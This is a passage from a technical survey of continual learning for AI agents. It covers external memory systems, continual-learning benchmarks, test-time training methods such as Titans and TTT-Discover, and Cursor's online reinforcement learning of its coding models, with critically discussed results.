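A transcript loses nothing but soon fills the window. A strategy takes up one line and may help with a database the agent has never seen, but it is only as good as the judgement that produced it. ReasoningBank forms its strategies by sampling several attempts at a task and comparing those that an AI judge considers successful with those it considers failures. ACE, short for agentic context engineering, updates one playbook after each task. An executable skill saves the agent from working out the same steps again. (The code in a skill is a tool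 that the agent runs. Agents that alter their own program are a different matter.)

Zhou and colleagues measured how much executable skills help Gemini 3.1 Flash on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of practical questions that need web search and other tools, with 100 used for learning and 65 for testing. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions, with 788 used for learning and 342 for testing. The comparison system retrieved skills and collected feedback in the same way but never improved its skills.

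| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Learning questions, first attempt | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Learning questions, after three rounds of improvement | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| New questions, with the improved skills | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| New questions, comparison system | 52.3% | 17.9% |

The rise on the learning questions is weak evidence of improvement, since the agent was retrying questions after a judge with the reference answers had marked them. On new GAIA questions, the agent did about as well as on its first attempt at the learning questions. Zhou and colleagues found that it never used most of the improved skills, because no new question was similar enough to those it had learned from. On Humanity's Last Exam, which groups its questions by subject, a skill from one biology question often helped with another.

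### Where the lessons come from

An agent may be unable to identify why it failed. Wu and colleagues describe a competition problem about seating eight people on 16 chairs so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The model failed all five attempts because it solved the more familiar problem in which no two people may sit next to each other. ReasoningBank could not extract a lesson, because it needs at least one correct attempt to compare with the others.

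After a failure, U-Mem instead asks a stronger model for help, then the same stronger model with tools such as a code interpreter, and, as a last resort, an expert. In the experiments, an even stronger model stood in for the expert. U-Mem then compares the correct solution with its own and stores the difference. The results for a weaker and a stronger base model follow, as percent accuracy on new questions.

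| | No memory | ReasoningBank | U-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 (30 mathematics problems), Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

The AIME gains amount to about two problems out of 30. U-Mem's lead over ReasoningBank also comes partly from its teachers, so its memory passes a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one. A leading model would have no stronger model to teach it, and would depend on people, tools and the results of its own actions.

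Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, studied feedback that a business would get anyway. Their agent handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. It handled each request four times, and the conversations varied because another model played the customer. One version of the agent kept no memory. A second was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The second and third versions then wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". After a failure with no correction, the agent could record only what to avoid, so that it would not store a guess as fact.

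| Average success over four attempts | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction | Reading the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not run | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 requests that it never solved without memory. One model's notes also helped another. Mistral did better with Sonnet's finished notes than with its own, partly because it had them from the first attempt. But even on its fourth attempt with its own notes, it solved only 23 of 97 (24%), so Sonnet's notes were probably also better in themselves.

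All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition once. The feedback was always correct, which a real customer's would not be. More importantly, nearly all the gain came from repeating the same requests. On the first round Mistral solved 6 requests without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections, even though by the later requests its store already held lessons from most of the others. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to each request depending on a separate rule. They also argue that a stored answer would not have worked with a customer who behaves differently each time. That is fair, but the result is still closer to what Lenton and colleagues call memorization than to generalization.

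### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench to test whether agents learn across different problems that share a structure. They included a task only if an inexperienced agent scored well below the maximum, the model could not know the shared structure from training, and earlier problems contained information about later ones. Two or three experts in each field then checked that the task was realistic.

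| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those now silent | Reporting the occupied frequencies correctly |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | A correct fix in fewer steps |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets from five studies | Which traits predict survival, despite each study's bias | Better survival estimates |
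| Database questions | 40 | Table names, units and oddities | A correct answer after fewer queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The habits of three types of opponent | Money won |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and effects of price in three stores | Smaller forecast errors |

The study compared the simplest approach, replaying the full history in the context, with several other systems, including ACE and the notepad that the model updates. Mem0 is a commercial system that extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compact their history when it gets long. The table shows results for eight of the 12 pairings of system and model. Gain is the normalised gain, and reward is relative to GPT-5.4 without experience.

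| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost of a run (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
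| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Replaying the full history with Sonnet gave the highest reward and the highest gain. ACE with Sonnet cost 3.4 times as much and gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain replay beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for overall reward but slightly overstates the result for gain, because Mem0 matched full history's gain on GPT-5.4 and the margins of error were wide, at about 6 points for Mem0 and 9 for full history.

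The individual tasks are more informative than the average because the systems ranked differently on them. On radio monitoring, GPT-5.4 with full history gained 26.4 points in total over the 90 scans, against 14.0 for Mem0 and nearly nothing for ACE. On the database questions, Mem0 gained more, with 12.9 points over 40 questions against 8.3 for full history. A plausible reason is that a radio report must list every channel ever seen, which favours keeping the full history, while a database question needs only one or two facts, which a search can find. On the disease studies, no system learned much. Spurious correlations in single studies seem to have misled the agents.

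Notes can seriously hurt performance, as they did in poker. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) without experience, 340 with the full history and 115 with its notepad. The opponent's style changes four times during the task, so notes about one style may have lost Sonnet money against the next.

The sequences in this benchmark are short. Even 120 hands of poker are a small fraction of what an agent would handle in a year, and replay becomes more expensive and less accurate with every token kept. Asawa and colleagues have shown that, over tens of problems, a memory system is worth using only if it beats replay, and that most of the systems they tried did not. Over thousands of problems, replay would no longer be possible, and their results don't show which memory system would then work best.

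### Four gates between a lesson and a better result

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) presents memory as a route to recursive self-improvement and proposes a test with four gates. The lesson must still be in the store (preservation), the agent must retrieve it (access) and act on it (utilisation), and acting on it must improve the result (effect). Failures at different gates need different repairs.

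A system can lose information when it compresses its notes. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the stored facts and silently dropped rules about how the agent should behave. Merging notes can also overwrite an old record that was still correct.

Access fails when the lesson is stored but the search doesn't return it, as with the note about the new price column. Older notes are more at risk because newer ones can push them down the ranking until the search no longer returns them. The unused skills on GAIA also failed at access, but better search wouldn't have helped because no tasks matched them.

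In the disease studies in Continual Learning Bench, the agent failed to use relevant information it had already seen. By the fifteenth dataset it had seen three earlier studies with information on patient groups that the current one left out. It dismissed those groups as belonging to "a different study schema", gave all 28 of them the same estimate, and scored close to the naive baseline. In the sales task the agent followed the latest feedback too closely. It forecast flat sales of a king-size bed frame, decided after one round that this was too low, and then forecast growth of about 16% a year. It gave little weight to the earlier years of data, which should have steadied the forecast.

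The effect gate is the most troublesome, because here the memory works as designed and the result still gets worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 12 rounds of faulty programs to repair, covering nine families of mistakes, such as range-boundary and ordering mistakes. After each round, the system could propose a skill (an instruction of 360 characters), and automatic tests decided whether to keep it. In all eight runs it kept one skill, for boundary mistakes. That skill raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.46 on one other family and by 0.23 on another. Averaged over all rounds, the agent scored 0.775 with no new skill, 0.713 with the skill used everywhere, and 0.816 with the skill used only for boundary tasks. All three averages were calculated from the same recorded repairs,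 so the difference comes entirely from where the skill applied.

After 27 further runs of 12 rounds, with the task families in random order, Cheng and colleagues also deliberately gave each family the wrong skill. The final score was 0.862 with the right skill, 0.764 with none and 0.686 with the wrong one. By these numbers, an agent that always retrieves a skill needs to pick the right one at least 44% of the time to do better than an agent that uses none. The agent was told which family each task belonged to, which it wouldn't be in real work. When a trained classifier chose the family, the average over all rounds fell from 0.848 to 0.810, not far above the 0.793 of an agent without new skills. The tests for accepting a skill also held scores down. A looser rule led to a final score of 0.953, although 11 of the 287 skills it accepted lowered the next score.

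Stale notes fail at the same stage. Halfway through the database task, the company migrates its database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. Asawa and colleagues often saw leading systems keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Repeated summarising can make this worse. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from 2026, reports an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model kept consolidating an agent's notes. The notes helped at first, then helped less, and eventually made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory. The damage depended on how much the system had written, not on any single bad note.

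Finally, gains level off, since a new lesson that repeats an old one passes the first three gates and changes nothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, Zhou and colleagues found that the first round of skill improvement produced the largest gain and later rounds produced smaller ones. In Cheng and colleagues' 27 random-order runs, the agent acquired 63 skills, each the first for its family. It returned 17 times to a family for which it already had a skill and never found a better one. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had little to gain from skills, scoring 0.914 with family skills and 0.909 without. U-Mem's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 37.8% to 52.4% as its experience grew to 1,000 questions. Accuracy was also 52.4% in the main experiment, which used 2,000 questions, so the second thousand seems to have added nothing, although Wu and colleagues stress that accuracy did not plateau.

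Zhou and colleagues explain the levelling off with a bound from earlier theoretical work:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}(r_M) + \delta_M\Big)$$

The gap is the difference in long-run reward between the agent and the best possible way of using such a memory. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. The distance $r_M$ is the farthest a new task can be from its nearest stored skill, $\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model's error when it applies a skill to a task that far away, and $\delta_M$ is the error from retrieving the wrong skill. As the store fills up, new tasks lie closer to stored skills, both errors shrink, and each further skill reduces them less. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it multiplies the sum of the two errors by $200R_{\max}$, but the gap can never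 exceed $20R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when the errors add up to less than 0.1. Its general shape fits the experiments, in which a fixed model with a growing store of skills approaches a ceiling that only a better model or better retrieval can raise.

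## Weight updates that last for one session or one problem

External memory doesn't change the model, so any limits that come from the model remain. In test-time training, the system takes gradient steps on some of the model's weights while it works on an input, and normally restores the old weights afterwards. Researchers use this to process long texts, training the model on the text as it reads so that the weights hold information that would otherwise fill the context window. They also use it on hard problems, where the model makes many attempts at one problem and trains on the results.

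A model that updates its weights for one session or problem only has to do well on that one, while a fixed-weight model has to handle every input it might receive with the same limited set of weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s, when statisticians fitted a new model for each prediction, using only the data points nearest to the case being predicted. This let even a straight-line model follow a curve.

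### Training on a text while reading it

Tandon and colleagues explain the reading method using a transformer with all its attention layers removed, so it can use only the current token to predict the next one. Suppose this model reads a report in which "Marie Dubois" appears on page 1 and "Marie" appears again on page 300, with each name counted as one token. On page 300, the model has no basis for predicting the surname.

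To give it a memory, they let it train as it reads. At each position $t$ the model predicts the token $x_t$, compares its prediction with the token that really comes next, and takes a gradient step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad \ell_t(W) = -\log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}; W)$$

This inner update is the same step as in pre-training, applied to the user's text. It needs no human labels because the text supplies the right answers. The update on page 1 raises the probability the model gives to "Dubois" after "Marie", and some of that increase may last until page 300.

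An ordinary model gains little from test-time training. On short sequences of 128 tokens, updating its weights on the text was only slightly better than leaving them unchanged. Pre-training optimizes the weights to work well as they are, not after the few updates that test-time training makes.

### Preparing the starting weights

The remedy is a second, outer layer of training, which takes place before deployment. The developer treats each training sequence as if a user had just supplied it, runs all the inner updates on it, and averages the losses along the way:

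$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\ell_1(W_0) + \ell_2(W_1) + \dots + \ell_T(W_{T-1})}{T}$$

The developer then adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce this average. The later weights, from $W_1$ on, come from gradient steps that began at $W_0$, so the calculation has to differentiate through those steps, which requires gradients of gradients. After deployment, the model performs only the inner updates.

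A hypothetical model with one weight $w$ shows why the starting point matters. It receives two kinds of text equally often. Its loss is $w^2$ on the first kind, where the best value of $w$ is 0, and $4(w-1)^2$ on the second, where the best value is 1. One inner gradient step of size 0.1 moves $w$ 20% of the way to the best value on the first kind of text and 80% of the way on the second.

| | Best start without updates ($w = 0.8$) | Best start before one update ($w = 0.2$) |
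|---|---|---|
| Average loss before the update | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Average loss after the update | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The starting point that is better for learning is three times worse if the model doesn't learn. It lies close to the value that the model would be slow to reach, because one update covers most of the distance to the other value. In the test without attention layers, a model prepared by outer training predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

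### A short attention window and changing weights

For texts of realistic length, Tandon and colleagues put back some attention. A gradient step for every token would be slow and unstable, so their model takes one step per 1,000 tokens. To cover the text between steps, it also attends to the latest 8,000 tokens. The updates change only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network. The model pairs each of these layers with a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, which protects some of what it learned in pre-training.

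They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,000, and then fine-tuned it on books for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. At every length, its average loss was slightly lower than that of a transformer with full attention. Two other designs that compress the past into a fixed-size state, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell further behind full attention as the text got longer. The new model took the same time per token however long the text was. At 128,000 tokens, it processed text 2.7 times faster than the full-attention model on an H100 chip.

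Most of the advantage in loss came from the early part of each text, and it was there even before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can be specialized for predicting the present stretch of text, since later updates will adapt them to the rest. Near the end of the context, after the weights had been updated on the most text, the two models predicted about equally well.

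The results were different for exact recall, which the researchers tested by hiding a pass-key in irrelevant text and asking the model for it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the share of the text that fits in the 8,000-token attention window.

| Length of the text in tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text inside the window | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |
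| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 8,000-token window, no test-time training | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| 8,000-token window with test-time training | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |

The trained model found the key about as often as the key would fall inside the window by chance, so the weight updates seem not to have helped. This makes sense because a random key barely helps to predict the other tokens, and 1,000 tokens share one gradient step. The method learns the style and subject of a text well but isolated details poorly. An agent that needs the exact name of a database column would still have to look it up.

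The memory needed no longer grows with the length of the text. In a model with 760 million weights, the updated layers held 88 million numbers, or about 176 MB at two bytes each, whether the text had ten thousand tokens or ten million. But each user's session needs its own copy of those layers, just as it needs its own cache in an ordinary model.

Training is the main practical obstacle. Computing gradients of gradients made it 3.4 times slower than normal at a context of 8,000 tokens, and developers do most of their pre-training at such short lengths. Tandon and colleagues propose starting from an ordinary pre-trained transformer and adding the outer training at the end, but they leave this for future work.

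### Surprise, momentum and decay

An alternative is to leave the main model alone and train a small separate network as its memory. *Titans*, from Google Research, is the best-known design of this kind. It follows earlier work such as *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), which used outer training to choose what a model should practise on while reading. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a memory network $\mathcal{M}$ for the distant past. The memory turns each token into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as attention does, and learns to produce the value when it receives the key:

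$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The gradient of this loss serves as a measure of surprise. If the memory already predicts the value correctly, the gradient is zero and there is nothing to store. The full update has two more parts:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

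The first term of $S_t$ is momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. The factor $1-\alpha_t$ is decay, which shrinks old content to make room for new. During outer training, the model learns how to set the three rates $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ based on the current token. For example, it can clear the memory when the subject of the text changes by setting $\alpha_t$ close to 1.

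Suppose the memory is a single number $m$, starting at 0, and every key is 1. Let $\eta = 0.5$, $\theta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The first token has the value 5 but the memory predicted 0, so the gradient is $2(0-5) = -10$ and $m$ becomes 1.0. The second token has the value 1, which the memory predicts exactly, so the gradient is 0. Decay alone would reduce $m$ to 0.9, but momentum carries over half of the previous update, so $m$ rises to 1.4. A surprising token therefore keeps affecting the memory for a while, which the researchers compare to the way a shock holds a person's attention. On a long-context task, the memory network on its own scored 92.7%, compared with 87.1% without momentum and 85.6% without decay.

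The models had between 170 and 760 million weights and trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. At the largest size, the two best versions of *Titans* averaged 52.5% on a set of common-sense tests, against 48.6% for a transformer. On texts of 16,000 tokens, the version that feeds its memory's output into attention found hidden items between 95% and 98% of the time. Behrouz and colleagues also report that it works beyond 2 million tokens, and that a small version fine-tuned on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through very long texts, beat GPT-4. The win over GPT-4 is little evidence of general ability, because the small model had trained on the same kind of problem.

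The recall results also contrast with those of Tandon and colleagues, who tested another memory that learns to link keys with values. They describe it as similar in construction to *Titans*, but it found the pass-key in 43% of texts of 16,000 tokens and 1% of texts of 128,000. The models and training differed, so one result doesn't refute the other. Independent replication would help, but *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, describes the original results as difficult to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices open.

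### Blocks that change at different speeds

A transformer's keys and values change with every token, while its feed-forward weights never change after training. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but cannot form new ones. They propose adding a series of blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes.

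In an invented example, a fast block updates every 100 tokens, a middle block every 1,000 and a slow block every 10,000, so in a 50,000-token session they update 500, 50 and 5 times. The fast block learns a new name almost at once but may soon overwrite it, while the slow block learns less and keeps it longer. Because the blocks form a loop, one block can partly recover lost knowledge from another. The researchers' own model, Hope, combines such blocks with a relative of *Titans* that also learns its own update rule.

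The researchers tested Hope on learning a new language, answering questions about new documents, learning new categories one after another, and finding information in long texts. They call the results promising and their models proofs of concept, so the work does not show that the design succeeds at frontier scale. The design covers only learning during use and leaves out the replay of memories during sleep, which the researchers consider at least as important in the brain.

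### Adding the updates to an existing model

Developers with an expensive trained model will want to keep it. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, a paper from ByteDance and Peking University presented at the ICLR conference, therefore use a part that every transformer already has. They update the last table of weights in the feed-forward layer, $W_{\text{down}}$, after each chunk of text:

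$$W_{\text{down}}^{(i)} = W_{\text{down}}^{(i-1)} + \eta\,\hat V_{[i]}^{\top} Z_{[i]}$$

Here $Z_{[i]}$ is the layer's internal activity for the tokens in chunk $i$, and $\hat V_{[i]}$ is a target built from the tokens that follow each of them. In the earlier example, the update links the activity for "Marie" with the token "Dubois". When "Marie" appears again, similar activity passes through the changed table and raises the score of "Dubois". Many earlier methods trained the memory to reproduce the current token, which would link "Marie" with itself. Feng and colleagues prove for a simplified transformer that the new target raises the score of the correct next token and that the old target has almost no effect on it.

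The update also takes little compute because it needs no gradients from the rest of the network. The changes add up, so they can be computed for all the chunks at once. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

The method still requires some outer training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on about 35 billion more tokens, and gave an unmodified copy the same training for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

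| Context in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | 96.6 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| With in-place updates | 96.1 | 95.6 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 43.9 |

The advantage is larger above 32,000 tokens than below, but it peaks at 4.4 points at 64,000 and is 2.2 points at both longer lengths, so it does not widen steadily with length, as Feng and colleagues' description suggests. Both models perform poorly at 256,000 tokens, twice the length they were trained on. A model with 8 billion weights gained 2.1 points at 64,000 tokens and one with 14 billion gained 2.7, though the larger model's gain fell to 1.2 when both versions of it also used a standard technique for extending the context.

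### How far the reading methods have scaled

The three methods with directly comparable measurements differ in what they are good for.

| | End-to-end training | *Titans* | In-place updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, in weights | 3 billion | 760 million | 14 billion |
| Longest text, in tokens | 128,000 | Over 2 million, by the researchers' account | 256,000, with a 4-billion model |
| Quality against a transformer | Slightly lower loss, but 6% against 99% on finding a pass-key | 52.5% against 48.6% on common-sense tests | 77.0% against 74.8% on long-context tests at 128,000 tokens |
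| Speed | Reads 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens, trains 3.4 times slower at 8,000 | One version trains faster than the rival designs | Negligible slowdown, by the researchers' account |

None of these experiments comes near frontier scale. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the open models that Xia and colleagues used as search agents, is about 28 times the size of the largest model in the table. The in-place method is the easiest to add to a large model but has the smallest gains. The end-to-end method most clearly saves time, but it cannot replace full attention where exact details matter.

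### Training on one problem

When a model trains on a text, the next tokens serve as the training targets. A puzzle doesn't come with its solution, so a model training to solve one needs some other signal of what a good answer looks like. Researchers have found several.

Some problems include worked examples that a model can train on. In ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each puzzle comes with a few. Akyürek and colleagues built a system that made altered copies of these examples and fine-tuned the model on them before it attempted the answer. A puzzle with three examples, for instance, gives three exercises, in each of which the model predicts one example from the other two. Rotating and mirroring the whole puzzle gives eight versions of it, and so 24 exercises.

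A system can also practise on related problems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad partly in this way. For each test problem, a language model wrote a set of easier problems, and the system trained on them by reinforcement learning. The practice problems have to be similar enough to the real one for the training to help, and easy enough for the system to solve some of them.

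A third substitute is the model's own majority vote. In a method called TTRL, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote will nearly always pick the right answer, and training will make the model more reliable. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually pick the wrong answer, and training will reinforce the mistake. The method makes a model more consistent, which improves its accuracy only on questions where its most common answer is already right.

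### Searching for one excellent solution

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method for problems where a program can score any proposed solution but nobody knows the best one. It trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a single problem for 50 steps.

1. The system picks eight earlier solutions from a store of everything it has tried.
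2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve on each of them, usually by writing code.
3. A program checks and scores all 512 attempts, and the system adds them to the store.
4. The system takes one gradient step, which makes the best attempts more likely.

To pick an earlier solution $s$, the system uses a rule adapted from game-playing programs:

$$\text{score}(s) = Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

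$Q(s)$ is the best result that has come from building on $s$, and $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. $T$ is the total number of attempts to build on any solution, $n(s)$ is the number that built on $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks each time the system returns to $s$, so the system moves on to less explored solutions.

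The gradient step also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries to raise the average score. A discovery needs one outstanding solution, and the other 25,599 attempts can be poor. So the method weights each attempt by an exponential of its score $R$, relative to the average for its group:

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R}}$$

The step makes an attempt more likely if $w$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. A further term penalizes drifting too far from the model's starting weights. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 2. Their values of $w$ are 0.06, 0.06, 0.46 and 3.41. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the third attempt more likely, because its score of 1 is above the average of 0.75. This method makes the third attempt less likely and only the fourth more likely.

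The method needs a graded score. On a hard pass-or-fail problem, every early attempt would probably score 0, so the same formula would give each a weight of exactly 1 and the step would favour none of them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that the method works only with continuous scores, and they name extending it to pass-or-fail problems and problems without a reliable check as the most important future work.

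### Results and cost

The researchers report every problem they tried. The "best of 25,600" column shows the same model's best result from the same number of independent attempts with fixed weights. Arrows show whether lower or higher is better.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
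| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound ↓ | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound ↑ | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix routine on an A100 chip, microseconds ↓ | 4,531 | none | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Matrix routine on an H100 chip, microseconds ↓ | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest ↑ | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
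| Production-planning contest ↑ | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

The method also improved a standard algorithm for removing noise from single-cell measurements. It raised the benchmark score on one dataset from 0.64 to 0.71, though OpenEvolve, a search program that uses the same model without training it, reached 0.70. The method set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality, or on a routine used in running DeepSeek's language models, for which the best human programs were about as fast. With a smaller model, it matched the best known results on packing circles into a square.

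The gains varied widely. On the A100 GPU, the matrix routine from the protein-structure program AlphaFold ran twice as fast as the best human version, even though the system had measured speed only on the H100. The two contest scores beat the previous best by about 0.01% or less. On the Erdős problem, plain repeated sampling with fixed weights already beat the earlier record, and it accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement over the best human bound.

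For the matrix routine, the researchers switched off parts of the method to find out where the gain came from. The table gives the fastest result they measured on an H100, in microseconds.

| | Ignoring earlier solutions | Building on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone barely reduced the time, while building on stored solutions alone cut it by more than half. Only combining the two beat the human record of 1,371. The store of solutions is a kind of external memory, so this is evidence that weight updates add to external memory, but poor evidence that they can replace it. Each setting ran only once, on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

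One run uses around 490 million tokens, an average of 19,000 per attempt, and costs about $500 on a commercial training service. That is cheap for a new mathematical bound or a routine that thousands of computers will run, but far too expensive for an everyday question.

Training on a precise score can also raise the score without producing a useful result, so someone still has to check the result. The reviewers of the matrix routine noted that it stores numbers at low precision, which the contest allowed but which could cause errors in full-scale work. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal program warned that better benchmark scores may not lead to better biological insight.

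### Back to the starting weights

All these methods normally discard what the weights have learned. Feng and colleagues reset their model at the end of each document, so that nothing leaks from one text into the next. TTT-Discover returns the best solution, and the next problem starts again from the original weights. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes another memory module for long texts, avoids the term "test-time training" for this reason and uses "test time memorization", because typically no skill carries over once the model clears its memory. (TTRL is a partial exception, because it trains on a whole set of test questions together, so what it learns from one can affect another.)

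A system that resets after every problem is stateless from one problem to the next, so it has no gain over a stateless baseline. If a laboratory spent $500 on each of 100 problems, it would pay $50,000, and the model would be no more skilled at the hundredth problem than at the first. The laboratory could reuse only text, such as winning programs saved in an external memory, because the adapter that learned to write them would be gone.

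There are reasons to discard a weight update after the session or problem it was made for. A model trained on one customer's documents could reveal them to another customer. Training on a single problem may also make a model worse at everything else, which is acceptable in TTT-Discover because the method only has to find one great solution. But training on one problem can teach a more general skill. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained by reinforcement learning on one problem from a set also got better at other problems in the set.

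Resetting makes most sense when successive inputs are unrelated. Tandon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot's control model trained on video of its workstation as it worked. The model improved much more when the researchers never reset it, because each new image resembled the ones before. An agent that works on the same codebase for months is in a similar position.

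## Lasting weight updates from deployment experience

An operator who keeps weight updates needs a reliable way to tell good experience from bad, because a harmful update affects every later request until someone removes it.

### From use to new weights

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how people use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a five-step cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

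1. Cursor logs how users respond to the current version of Composer, collecting billions of tokens of interaction.
2. It turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust the weights, and adjusts them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it replaces the version in use, and users' responses to the new version supply the data for the next cycle.

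The whole cycle takes about five hours. RLinf's guide *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop for code suggestions that adds an A/B test, in which some users get the old version and others the new one. The operator deploys the new version only if users accept more of its suggestions.

The cycle has to be short because of the way the training works. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the formula that Cursor uses for Tab, its model for predicting a programmer's next edit:

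$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\cdot R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and $R$ is the reward. $J$ is the average reward, which training tries to raise. A step in this direction makes each suggestion more likely in proportion to its reward. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model with its current weights $\theta$. After each update, Cursor must therefore deploy the new model to users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab in 2025.

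### Accepted and rejected suggestions

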